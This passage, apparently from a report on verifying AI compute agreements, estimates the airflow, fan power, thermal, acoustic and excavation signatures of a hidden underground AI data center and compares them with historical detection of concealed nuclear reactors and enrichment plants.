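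The radiators also need a lot of room. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a since-cancelled manual for bunker designers with text dating from 1986, recommends an air speed of 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second) through a radiator's core. At that speed, the cores would need a total face area of about 1,450 square metres.

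### Comparison with road tunnels and mines

Engineers move air underground on a large scale, though not this large. The Gotthard Road Tunnel runs for 16.9 km under the Swiss Alps. According to Tunnels and Tunnelling, its fans can supply 2,150 cubic metres of fresh air per second and extract as much stale air. Each of its four ventilation shafts carries 345 to 560 cubic metres per second. The standard case would need 20 to 32 such shafts for intake and as many for exhaust.

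Some mines need more air than the Gotthard. An expansion of El Teniente, a copper mine in Chile, requires about 4,000 cubic metres of air per second, and the original plan was to bring this in through eight parallel tunnels, each 7 metres wide and 7 metres high (Acuña and Soto, 2014, *Theoretical determination of the number of adits and cross-sectional area*). In Indonesia, the Deep Ore Zone mine needs 780 cubic metres per second from five large fans (Casten and Karmawan, 2000, *Commissioning of Two 750 kW Centrifugal Fans*). The nearby Grasberg Block Cave mine, among the largest of its type, has eight main ventilation tunnels, four for intake and four for exhaust (Melo, *Ventilation Planning at the P.T. Freeport Indonesia GBC Mine*).

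| Site | Airflow in one direction | Standard case as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ore Zone mine | 780 m³/s | 14 |
| Gotthard Road Tunnel | 2,150 m³/s | 5 |
| El Teniente expansion | 4,000 m³/s | 2.8 |

These are design figures, and the flow on an ordinary day may be lower. A metro is a poor comparison because it spreads its ventilation over many small shafts. If each shaft moved 100 cubic metres per second, a plausible round number, the standard case would need 110 shafts for the intake alone.

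So the airflow is within reach of known engineering, though it is nearly three times that of a very large mine. The rock at El Teniente allowed tunnels up to 9 metres square, each suited to about 700 cubic metres per second. Acuña and Soto put the cost of one at $38 million for a length of 2.2 km. The standard case would need 16 of these tunnels in each direction, for a total of about $1.2 billion. A state that can afford 100,000 AI chips could probably pay for them, and shorter tunnels would cost less.

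### The electricity for the fans

Like pumps, fans need power equal to the pressure loss times the flow, divided by their efficiency. The pressure loss comes from the tunnels, bends, grilles and radiators. At 70 percent efficiency, the fans need about 5 MW to overcome a loss of 300 pascals and about 16 MW for 1,000 pascals. The 16 MW is 8 percent of the standard case's electricity, enough to run about 13,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present average, but less than half of what a chiller would use.

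Whether the loss is nearer 300 or 1,000 pascals depends mostly on the tunnels. For a straight tunnel, Acuña and Soto use the standard formula

pressure loss = friction factor × length × perimeter × airflow² ÷ area³

With their values for a 7-metre tunnel carrying 500 cubic metres per second, the pressure loss is about 0.63 pascals per metre, or 1,390 pascals over the full 2.2 km. Chambers close to the surface could keep the loss near 300 pascals. If the intake and exhaust tunnels were each 2.2 km long, the fans would need about 44 MW to overcome friction alone.

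Existing installations show that 16 MW is not an upper limit. The five fans at the Deep Ore Zone mine are rated at 3.45 MW in total. At the same power per unit of air, the standard case would need 49 MW. The Gotthard's 23 MW of installed fans would scale up to 118 MW, though that system pushes air through kilometres of ducts beside the road and has capacity for fires. Switzerland is now renewing the Gotthard's ventilation and adding a second tube, for which the manufacturer TLT-Turbo is supplying 44 fans of up to 1 MW each.

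Smaller openings also require more power. At an air speed of 20 metres per second, the openings would shrink to 550 square metres each, but the pressure lost in the tunnels would at least quadruple.

The warm exhaust is lighter than the outside air, so it rises through a tall shaft as it would in a chimney, which helps the fans slightly. A column of air 15 °C warmer than its surroundings adds about 60 pascals of draught for every 100 metres of height. In winter, the Gotthard's operators once let the exhaust rise unaided through shafts up to 844 metres high.

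Military engineers ran into the same limits. The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) covers bunkers with air-cooled heat exchangers in underground cavities. It reports that fan power quickly becomes the largest electrical overhead once the pressure loss exceeds about 5 inches of water, or 1,250 pascals, and describes open air cooling as less practical the deeper the bunker. Part of the difficulty was protecting the openings against blast, which a hidden data center might not attempt.

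### Hot days and returning exhaust

A dry cooler loses capacity as the outside air warms, and burying it doesn't change that. A Rubin cluster can accept facility water at up to about 41 °C. Suppose a buried cooler can reject the full 200 MW when the intake air is at 25 °C, which leaves a gap of 16 °C. If the flows of air and water stay fixed, the heat it can reject is proportional to the gap:

capacity = 200 MW × (41 − intake temperature) ÷ 16

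On a 35 °C day the gap is 6 °C and the capacity drops to 75 MW. The operator would then have to slow the chips, add chillers or move more air.

The intake may also be warmer than the weather. If exhaust drifts back to the intake, as warm water drifted back to the power station at Sines, the cooler heats the same air twice. At full load the intake warms by

15 °C × r ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the share of the intake air that came from the exhaust. A share of 20 percent adds 3.75 °C. The table combines the two effects.

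| Outside air | Capacity with no exhaust returning | Capacity with 20 percent returning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 200 MW | 162 MW |
| 30 °C | 138 MW | 111 MW |
| 35 °C | 75 MW | 61 MW |

The Department of the Army therefore tells designers to size air-cooled systems for the worst-case air temperature. On a 35 °C day, a cooler that warmed the air by the same fraction of the available temperature difference would need about 18,000 cubic metres of air per second. Each opening would have to grow to 1,800 square metres, and the fans would draw 26 MW at a pressure loss of 1,000 pascals. A flow of 11,000 cubic metres per second therefore suits a site in a cool climate, or one that can reduce its computing during a heatwave.

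Separating the exhaust from the intake reduces the returning air. It also means longer tunnels and a site that extends over more ground.

### How the exhaust looks to a thermal camera

A thermal camera barely detects warm air, but the air warms whatever it touches. The lining of an exhaust shaft, its grille and any structure around it will settle close to the exhaust temperature, which here is 15 °C above the intake air. The pixel dilution formula then gives the contrast at each resolution.

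| Exhaust openings | In 100 m pixels | In 3.5 m pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One group totalling 1,100 m² | 1.7 °C in one pixel | 15 °C across about 90 pixels |
| 25 separate openings of 44 m², each in a different 100 m pixel | under 0.1 °C in each | 15 °C in three or four pixels at each opening |

The first result is five times the 0.33 °C estimated earlier for the fan openings of the cooling towers beside one Omaha building, partly because a dry cooler needs much more air than a tower. In a Landsat image, the signal from grouped openings would be close to the 2 °C an analyst might want for a single detection, and repeated night images could confirm it. Separate openings would be too small to show up in Landsat's pixels. HotSat, with its 3.5-metre resolution, should detect either arrangement on a clear night if its camera is pointed at the right place.

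The calculation assumes that the camera has a clear view of the warmed surfaces, as it would when looking down a vertical shaft. A tunnel that opens sideways from a hill hides most of its lining from above, so the camera would have to detect warmed ground in front of the mouth. If 1 percent of the heat, or 2 MW, passed from the exhaust into that ground, it could keep about 13,000 square metres 10 °C warmer than normal. Nobody has measured the share of heat that passes into the ground at an outlet of this size, and it would vary with the wind.

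Winter should make the exhaust easier to find. Cold air removes more heat, so the operator can slow the fans. The Corps of Engineers calculates that fans at half speed still provide at least half the cooling, using a fifth of the power. At half the airflow and full load, the exhaust would be 30 °C warmer than the outside air instead of 15 °C. That would double the contrast, unless the operator closed some of the openings.

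### Snow, fog and noise

The same 2 MW would melt about 500 tonnes of snow a day. If the snow held 100 millimetres of water, the exhaust could clear about 5,000 square metres in a day and would then keep the patch bare, which would be visible in an ordinary photograph. Mines, road tunnels and heated basements melt snow too, so an analyst would treat the patch as a reason to look more closely.

A dry cooler's exhaust is unlikely to form a visible plume unless it picks up moisture on the way out, for example from wet rock. The cooler adds heat to the air but no water vapour, so the air leaves further from saturation than it entered. According to the Department of the Army, evaporative cooling needs about half the airflow of direct air cooling but consumes 55 cubic feet of water per megawatt-hour. In the standard case, a buried cooling tower would use 7,500 cubic metres of water a day, and its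 nearly saturated exhaust would turn to white fog on cold mornings.

The fans would be loud. A common engineering estimate for the sound power of a fan, in decibels, is

sound power ≈ 40 + 10 × log₁₀(airflow) + 20 × log₁₀(pressure)

with airflow in cubic metres per second and pressure in pascals. For the standard case it gives 130 decibels at 300 pascals and 140 at 1,000. Over open ground, with nothing to muffle the fans, that would be 60 to 70 decibels at a distance of 1 km, about as loud as conversation or a busy street. Real installations would be quieter. The Corps of Engineers recommends slower fans, isolation and silencers wherever noise would exceed 85 decibels in occupied rooms. If such measures removed 30 decibels, the sound at 1 km would be hard to separate from wind and distant traffic. Silencers also resist the airflow, which adds to the fan power.

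An inspector near the fence could still detect the fans with a microphone. Fans running at a steady speed produce steady tones, and a cluster would need them day and night during a training run.

### The shafts and the excavated rock

The openings are the most dependable evidence. The best commercial satellite photographs have pixels of about 30 centimetres, so a tunnel mouth 7 metres wide would span more than 20 of them. A roof or grille can break up its outline, but 11,000 cubic metres of air per second must still pass through the openings. An analyst can therefore use the total open area to estimate an upper limit on the heat rejected, much as Epoch AI does with the number and size of fans.

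Excavation leaves rock to dispose of. Two sets of openings totalling 2,200 square metres and reaching 100 metres into the ground would displace 220,000 cubic metres of solid rock, or around 330,000 once broken up. That is almost as much as was removed to build the American command bunker in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen operate America's fortress* reports that builders there removed more than 460,000 cubic yards of debris, about 350,000 cubic metres, in 367 days of excavation. The chambers for the computers and coolers would add more rock. A verifier could look for the spoil heaps in archived images, though a state with a mine or a tunnel under construction nearby would have an innocent explanation.

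The amount of ventilation would be harder to explain. A mine needs air in proportion to its workforce, vehicles and ore, so observers would expect an underground works with nearly three times the planned airflow of the El Teniente copper mine to produce a lot of copper.

### Holding the heat in a tank

Hardened bunkers can also do without outdoor coolers for a while. When an attack is expected, the crew seals the openings and sends the waste heat into stored water. In the standard case, one day's heat warms about 138,000 cubic metres of water by 30 °C. That is 55 Olympic swimming pools, so a 100-day training run would need 5,500.

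The tanks in real bunkers are much smaller. Jensen, in *Touring CMAFS an eye-opening experience*, reports that Cheyenne Mountain has three reservoirs, including one for diesel fuel, which together hold more than 4.5 million gallons and are also used for cooling. Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* gives 4.5 million gallons for the cooling water alone. Even that much water, about 17,000 cubic metres, could absorb the standard case's heat for only three hours. Filling the entire excavation with water would extend this to two and a half days at most.

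Such tanks are adequate for bunkers because their heat load is small. In a worked example, the Corps of Engineers sizes a reservoir for 2 million British thermal units per hour (0.59 MW) for 10 days. That load is about 1/340 of the standard case. The rock around the reservoir also absorbs some of the heat.

Using ice would shrink the tank but not change the conclusion. According to the Corps of Engineers, a reservoir of solid ice absorbs about two and a half times as much heat as one filled with water at rock temperature, so absorbing a day's heat would take 55,000 cubic metres of ice. But a refrigeration plant would first have to freeze the water, and it would release the heat it removed, plus the heat from the electricity it used, into the air.

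A smaller tank that stored heat by day and released it at night would not eliminate the shafts either. The coolers would have to reject 400 MW over 12 hours at night, which would require twice the airflow if the air again warmed by 15 °C. A bunker-sized tank can, however, let an operator stop the fans for an hour or two. A single thermal image showing no heat is therefore weak evidence that a suspected site is idle, and a verifier needs images from different times of day.

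Even the military does not use stored water for routine operation, but keeps the tank cold for an attack. Department of the Army guidance is to reject all waste heat to the atmosphere in peacetime, and its plans for the deeper bunkers use an ordinary, unprotected cooling tower on the surface. Unlike a bunker's owner, the owner of a hidden cluster would mind if a satellite saw the tower.

### A data center inside a mountain

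Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on the west coast of Norway, operates in a former olivine mine and is cooled by water from the fjord (Data Centre Magazine, *Lefdal Mine Data Center*, 2026). BeBeez reports twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each on one level of the mine. Their total capacity of 90 MW is 45 percent of the standard case.

The site also suits AI hardware. It supports liquid-cooled racks of 300 kW, more than a Rubin rack can draw, and its designers are working on 400 kW. Norway's national supercomputing company, Sigma2, keeps its machines there. The operator, Lefdal Mine Data Centers, advertises a PUE below 1.15, although Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* gives the 1.15 figure for racks of only 5 kW.

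The site has room to grow. Business Norway lists 120,000 square metres of existing underground floor space. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* (2023) reports that the operator added 60 MW of grid capacity in 2023. An interview in Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* mentions a further 80 MW within two to three years.

Air cooling would have been much more awkward at Lefdal. Removing 90 MW with air that warms by 15 °C would take about 5,000 cubic metres per second, more than the airflow of the whole El Teniente expansion. Fjord water that warms by 10 °C can remove the same heat with a little over 2 cubic metres per second, which fits in a pipe 1.2 metres wide. Lefdal is only one site beside a cold fjord, so it doesn't show what a state would do in a desert or on a plain, where water may be scarce. But where an underground site has deep water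 next to it, a verifier should search the water for a warm discharge before searching the hillside for shafts.

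## Hidden and monitored nuclear reactors as a test of concealed cooling

Nuclear weapons programmes faced the problem of concealing their cooling long before AI developers did, and on a larger scale. A *production reactor*, which makes plutonium for weapons, gives off tens to thousands of megawatts of heat, and most operators release nearly all of it as waste. Some governments hid such reactors, one inside a mountain, while foreign analysts spent years trying to find them.

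### What the first thermal satellites could see

In 2000 Hui Zhang and the physicist Frank von Hippel examined whether commercial satellites could help verify a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Their study in *Science & Global Security* covers production reactors and plants that enrich uranium by using compressors to force a gas through thousands of porous barriers. More than 90 percent of the compressors' electricity becomes heat. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang 2000) presents that study's main results and adds further cases.

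The photographs came from CORONA, an American spy satellite programme whose best cameras resolved about 1.8 metres. The thermal images came from Landsat-5 and had pixels 120 metres wide.

| Site | Heat | Cooling | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk-7, Russia | reactors of about 1,200 and 1,900 MW | 14 towers | vapour plumes in a 1971 photograph |
| Portsmouth, Ohio (enrichment) | up to about 2,260 MW | towers with fans | warm plumes and hot roofs |
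| Chernobyl, Ukraine | four power reactors | shared pond | warm water gone after the 1986 accident |
| Jiuquan, China | reactor of 250 MW at first | 6 towers | towers in photographs, even during construction |
| Lanzhou, China (enrichment) | up to 77 MW | beside the Yellow River | no clear warmth from the roof in 1989 |
| Brookhaven, New York | reactor of 60 MW | towers | no convincing thermal signal |

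Jiuquan is the closest match to the standard case. A photograph from October 1965 shows four of its cooling towers finished and two under construction, about a year before the reactor started. An analyst could therefore have identified the site before it gave off any heat.

The two smallest heat sources, Brookhaven and Lanzhou, left no clear trace in Landsat-5's images. The Carnegie Endowment obtained one image of Brookhaven from a day when the reactor was running and one from a day when it was shut down, and found no convincing sign of heat in the first. The Lanzhou result is harder to interpret because the plant may have been idle when the image was taken.

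Zhang gives a rule for when a sensor can detect a warm patch smaller than its pixel. It is the dilution formula used earlier, in another form:

warm area × temperature difference > pixel area × smallest detectable difference

The right-hand side, which is the detection threshold, is 7,000 to 14,000 m²·°C for Landsat-5 and about 1,600 m²·°C for ASTER, a sensor launched in 1999 with 90-metre pixels. The fan openings beside one of Google's Omaha buildings come to 3,300 m²·°C, assuming they are 10 °C warmer than the ground, so ASTER could have detected them but Landsat-5 could not. HotSat-2's threshold is only about 25 m²·°C if its camera is as sensitive as HotSat-1's. A miss by Landsat-5 in 1989 is therefore weak evidence about what a verifier would miss now.

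Warm water is easier to detect than a tower because it spreads. Zhang cites estimates that a cooling pond needs 2 to 8 square kilometres to shed 1,000 MW. At that ratio, the standard case would need 0.4 to 1.6 square kilometres, or roughly 30 to 110 of Landsat-5's pixels. Zhang similarly thought that newer satellites would quite likely detect the discharge into the bay at Bombay from India's Cirus and Dhruva reactors, which total 140 MW. Zhang had no image to confirm this, and accepted that a deep, well-mixed discharge might not warm the surface.

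### Hot roofs at Portsmouth

The Portsmouth plant resembles a data center more closely than a reactor does, because it took in electricity and turned it into heat under very large roofs. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) studied those roofs in detail. An archive held about 200 Landsat-5 images from ten years, but only 50 (five a year) were usable, and Bernstein analysed two of them.

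On a breezy day in February 1991, the three roofs were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the scene average. On a calm day in March 1994, they were 18 to 22 °C warmer. According to plant records, operators shut down 85 to 90 percent of the equipment in one building in 1994, yet its roof was still nearly 18 °C above the average. It was only 4 °C cooler than the roof of the busiest building, and smoothing by the image supplier might explain half of that difference.

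Sunlight probably supplied part of the warmth, and Bernstein had no image of a fully idle building for comparison. The thermal images could show that the plant as a whole was very likely running, but not reliably that one building had almost stopped.

A data center's roof should be much cooler than a diffusion plant's. The gas in a diffusion plant has to stay hot or it will condense, so Bernstein assumed air at 60 °C under the ceiling. In that calculation, about a quarter of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature reaches the roof's surface, so on a 4 °C day the roof is 14 °C warmer than the outside air. Over a computer hall at 30 °C, the same roof would be about 6.5 °C warmer. A modern insulated roof might pass a fifteenth as much heat and be only about 0.5 °C warmer, like the roof of any heated warehouse.

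Bernstein concluded that thermal images were not robust enough to verify a treaty on their own, partly because a plant's owner could take countermeasures. The images could still prompt an inspection or make routine inspections less frequent.

### From warm water to megawatts

An analyst who finds a warm discharge from once-through cooling can use the heat balance to calculate how much heat it carries from the water's flow and temperature rise.

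The equation works well when the data are good, as they are for the first Soviet production reactor, at the Mayak complex in the Urals. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, reports that after 1954 its operators raised the cooling-water flow to 7,000 cubic metres an hour and the outlet temperature to 95 °C. If the intake water was at 20 °C, the equation gives 610 MW, close to the average of about 600 MW that Diakov reports for those years.

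A satellite can measure the two temperatures but not the flow. If each temperature reading has an independent error of 1 °C, the resulting error in power is about 2 percent for a rise of 75 °C, 14 percent for the standard case's rise of 10 °C, and 70 percent for a discharge that the operator has diluted to 2 °C above the sea. If an analyst guesses the flow from the size of a pump house and is wrong by a factor of two, the power estimate will be wrong by the same factor, on top of the temperature error.

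The size of a warm-water plume can't replace a measurement of flow. Zhang cites two Landsat-5 images of Lake Kyzyltash, which cooled the Mayak reactors. In August 1987 the plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In May 1993 it was larger and up to 15 °C warmer. Yet Diakov's dates and power levels imply that the reactors in service at Mayak could produce about 4,700 MW in 1987 and only 1,900 MW in 1993. Some may have been idle on the day of the first image, and the wind, the season and the pumping rate all affect a plume. Still, an analyst who relied on these two plumes would probably have concluded that reactor power had risen.

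The United States tried to improve on this with the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), a research satellite launched in March 2000. Its thermal pixels were 20 metres wide, half the width Zhang had expected. That June it imaged the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, which discharged roughly 1,300 MW into the sea. According to the MTI Project's *Thermal Discharge at Power Plants*, the images showed that the warm water could drift back to the plant's intake, and researchers could use them to simulate the discharge.

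An analyst can also estimate power by simulating the plume with different heat loads until it matches the one in the satellite image. This works only if the wind, tide and depth in the simulation are right, and the satellite's temperature measurements also contain errors. Near Pilgrim, the water temperature changed so sharply over short distances that researchers had to align each image very precisely before comparing it with thermometer readings from the water.

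Sensors close to a plant do much better. At one operating reactor, researchers estimated the power with a typical error of 3.5 percent or less by combining several kinds of cooling-system measurements. But they could calibrate their method against the reactor's true power, which a verifier at a secret site would not know.

### The reactors inside a mountain

Soviet planners considered from the beginning what cooling would reveal. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, wrote to its political chief, Lavrenti Beria, about where to build Mayak. In the letter, which Bukharin quotes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Kurchatov warned that steam from cooling towers would compromise the plant's concealment, especially in winter, and recommended Lake Kyzyltash because its water could cool the reactors without towers. The main objection was that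 enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov pointed out that the area had many other lakes of similar shape. Mayak's reactors avoided the steam, though by 1987 a civilian satellite could detect their heat in the lake.

The Soviet Union then hid the reactors themselves. In 1950 it began building a plutonium plant in tunnels beside the Yenisei, about 50 km from Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The first reactor started in August 1958 and two more followed. According to Diakov, each was designed for 1,450 MW and later reached 2,000 MW. The total of 6,000 MW is 30 times the standard case. *Saga of the Siberian Plutonium* gives a lower licensed limit of 1,600 MW per reactor for later years.

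All three reactors used cooling water from the Yenisei, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The environmental group Bellona reports that two of them discharged it directly back into the river until 1992. The third also supplied heat and electricity. If the river had received all 6,000 MW at its average flow of roughly 3,000 cubic metres per second, it would have warmed by nearly 0.5 °C after mixing. The standard case would warm it by less than 0.02 °C.

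Diakov explains the tunnels as protection against an American nuclear attack, so hiding the heat was not their main purpose. *Plant inside the Mountain* (2020), an account by Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, adds that planners chose the site for its distance from possible enemy air bases and the depth of rock above it. Even so, the huge reactor complex lacked the reactor buildings and rows of towers that CORONA photographed at Tomsk.

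American intelligence heard about the site before it made any plutonium, from a CIA source who had been there in mid-1957. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) summarises the source's report of eight watchtowers, installations "entirely underground" and a "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft. The heat must have come from something other than a reactor, because the first reactor did not start for another year.

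Confirmation took much longer. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarises an American estimate, with figures up to mid-1961, that identifies only two plutonium sites, one near Kyshtym (Mayak) and the other near Tomsk. The estimators thought there might be more but lacked the evidence to confirm any. By then the first reactor at Krasnoyarsk had been running for almost three years.

The American name for the site appears in the title of a January 1965 CIA memo, *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR*. Bukharin finds that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that made plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It therefore identified the site between three and six and a half years after start-up.

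The available evidence suggests that informants and surface photographs identified the plant. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) lists railway tunnels into the mountain, steam pipes and power lines leading to the underground area, heating plants and the site of a former labour camp. Bukharin reports that more than 27,000 prisoners were in the town in 1953, a workforce that would have been hard to conceal from the air. The photo interpreters mention no warm water, although the declassified text covers mainly the town and its surface factories. They also had trouble working out what buildings were for, and could not determine what one large group of factories made.

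CORONA used ordinary film, which does not record water temperature, so we can learn little from this case about whether a modern thermal camera would have detected 6,000 MW of heat in the Yenisei. Ordinary photographs might have shown open water downstream of the plant in winter. That clue became less useful after 1967, when a hydroelectric dam began operating upstream of Krasnoyarsk. The dam's discharge also keeps a long stretch of the river free of ice.

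### Al Kibar, discovered before it ran

Syria built a much smaller reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. American intelligence officials, who presented their case publicly in April 2008, judged that the design closely followed that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The Yongbyon reactor has a thermal power of about 25 MW, an eighth of the standard case. Removing 25 MW of heat would take 0.6 cubic metres of water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. That heat would have warmed the Euphrates by about 0.01 °C after mixing, at a river flow of 500 cubic metres per second.

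The Syrian site had no cooling tower. A pump house at the river was to supply water through a buried pipe. Plain outer walls and a false roof hid the reactor building's resemblance to the one at Yongbyon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in November 2008 that the site had enough pumping capacity for a reactor of the alleged size. In 2011 it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, which Syria denied.

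According to the American officials, signs of a joint project with North Korea led analysts to begin searching satellite images of the region in 2005. The analysts found the building but could not tell what it was until the spring of 2007, when they received photographs taken inside it during construction.

The reactor had never started, so it produced no waste heat, and the case can't show whether a thermal camera would have detected a running reactor. It does suggest that the missing cooling tower and plain walls delayed recognition, since analysts could see the building for some time without understanding what it was. The pump house did little to help them identify it, because farms along the Euphrates also pump water from the river.

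### Yongbyon, where the location is known

North Korea declared its Yongbyon reactor to the IAEA in 1992, so analysts only have to work out whether it is running. They used to look for vapour above its cooling tower. North Korea blew up the tower in 2008 during disarmament talks, then restarted the reactor in 2013 and cooled it with river water. Analysts then began to watch the outfall. In December 2023 the IAEA, whose inspectors had left the country in 2009, interpreted warm water from a second, newer reactor at the site as a sign that this one had started too.

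High-resolution thermal images became available in the same year. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project in which analysts and students compared images from HotSat-1 with ordinary photographs and confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating. Stanford HAI does not identify the reactor, but all the reactors North Korea is known to have run are at Yongbyon.

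The North Korean result is encouraging for a verifier because the reactors' heat loads are small. The older reactor produces about 25 MW, and outside estimates put the newer one at roughly 100 MW. SatVu's *High res high confidence real world thermal intelligence* promotes 3.5-metre images as a way to detect warm discharges even in darkness, and that result gives the claim some independent support.

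Knowing the location makes the task much easier, because the analyst can compare the same outfall before and after a suspected start and ignore other warm spots on the river. Ordinary photographs may be enough at some sites. Analysts were already following the construction of a Chinese plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. Steam has appeared periodically since January from equipment beside the plant, and Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, infers that it has probably started up.

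### How closely a data center resembles these plants

The Soviet enrichment plants may be the best guide to what a verifier could learn about a hidden cluster. Bukharin reports that by 1965 American analysts had used overhead images and analysis of the electricity grid to make reasonably accurate estimates of the power entering the diffusion plants. They were much less certain how much uranium the plants enriched with that power, because they did not know how efficient the equipment was. A verifier who measured a cluster's heat without knowing its chips would have the same difficulty estimating how much computing it did.

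The analysts also missed a change of technology. The Soviet Union opened a pilot plant for enriching uranium in centrifuges in 1957 and was running a full industrial plant by 1964. American analysts estimated that year that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant uses about a tenth as much electricity as a diffusion plant with the same output. By that ratio, centrifuges could have matched Portsmouth's full production with about 230 MW and a tenth of the roof area. Epoch AI projects that heat per unit of computing at Omaha will fall as steeply over four years.

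Other differences make a cluster harder to find than a reactor. Water left Mayak's first reactor at 95 °C, while coolant leaves an AI rack at no more than about 55 °C, so a cluster's discharge is closer to the river's temperature. Reactors also release radioactive material. In 1990, investigators traced contamination from the Krasnoyarsk plant for more than 800 km down the Yenisei, far beyond the point where any warmth would have faded. A data center leaves nothing comparable in the water. It also doesn't need a tall stack or a plant to process used fuel, both of which analysts look for around a production reactor.

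A cluster needs an external electricity supply, whereas a production reactor makes its own heat from a few hundred tonnes of uranium. In this respect too, a cluster is more like an enrichment plant. Zhang lists high-voltage lines, a large switchyard and a nearby power station among the features that identify an enrichment plant.

The pattern of operation might help a verifier distinguish a reactor from an AI cluster. From 1950 to 1954, Mayak's first reactor ran for the equivalent of 94 full-power days in each cycle of about 103 days, and operators used the rest for refuelling and maintenance. A warm discharge that stops for about nine days every three and a half months would fit a reactor of that type better than a cluster, which has no fuel to change. A cluster's owner might pause it between training runs, so an irregular stop would be weak evidence either way.

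The historical record is also biased, because it contains only the sites that somebody discovered or a government later disclosed. This bias affects the Soviet case least, since historians can now use Russian documents and memoirs to compare what existed with what the Americans knew. Diakov counts fourteen graphite production reactors at three sites, and American intelligence had found all three sites by 1965. However, three sites make a small sample. Even if each site had only a 50% chance of discovery, analysts would have found all three one time in eight.

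Bukharin also thinks that some Soviet facilities without distinctive signatures escaped detection in the 1960s, including factories that made non-nuclear warhead parts. Most other states have not opened comparable records, so nobody can calculate how often a hidden reactor of 25 or 200 MW goes unnoticed.
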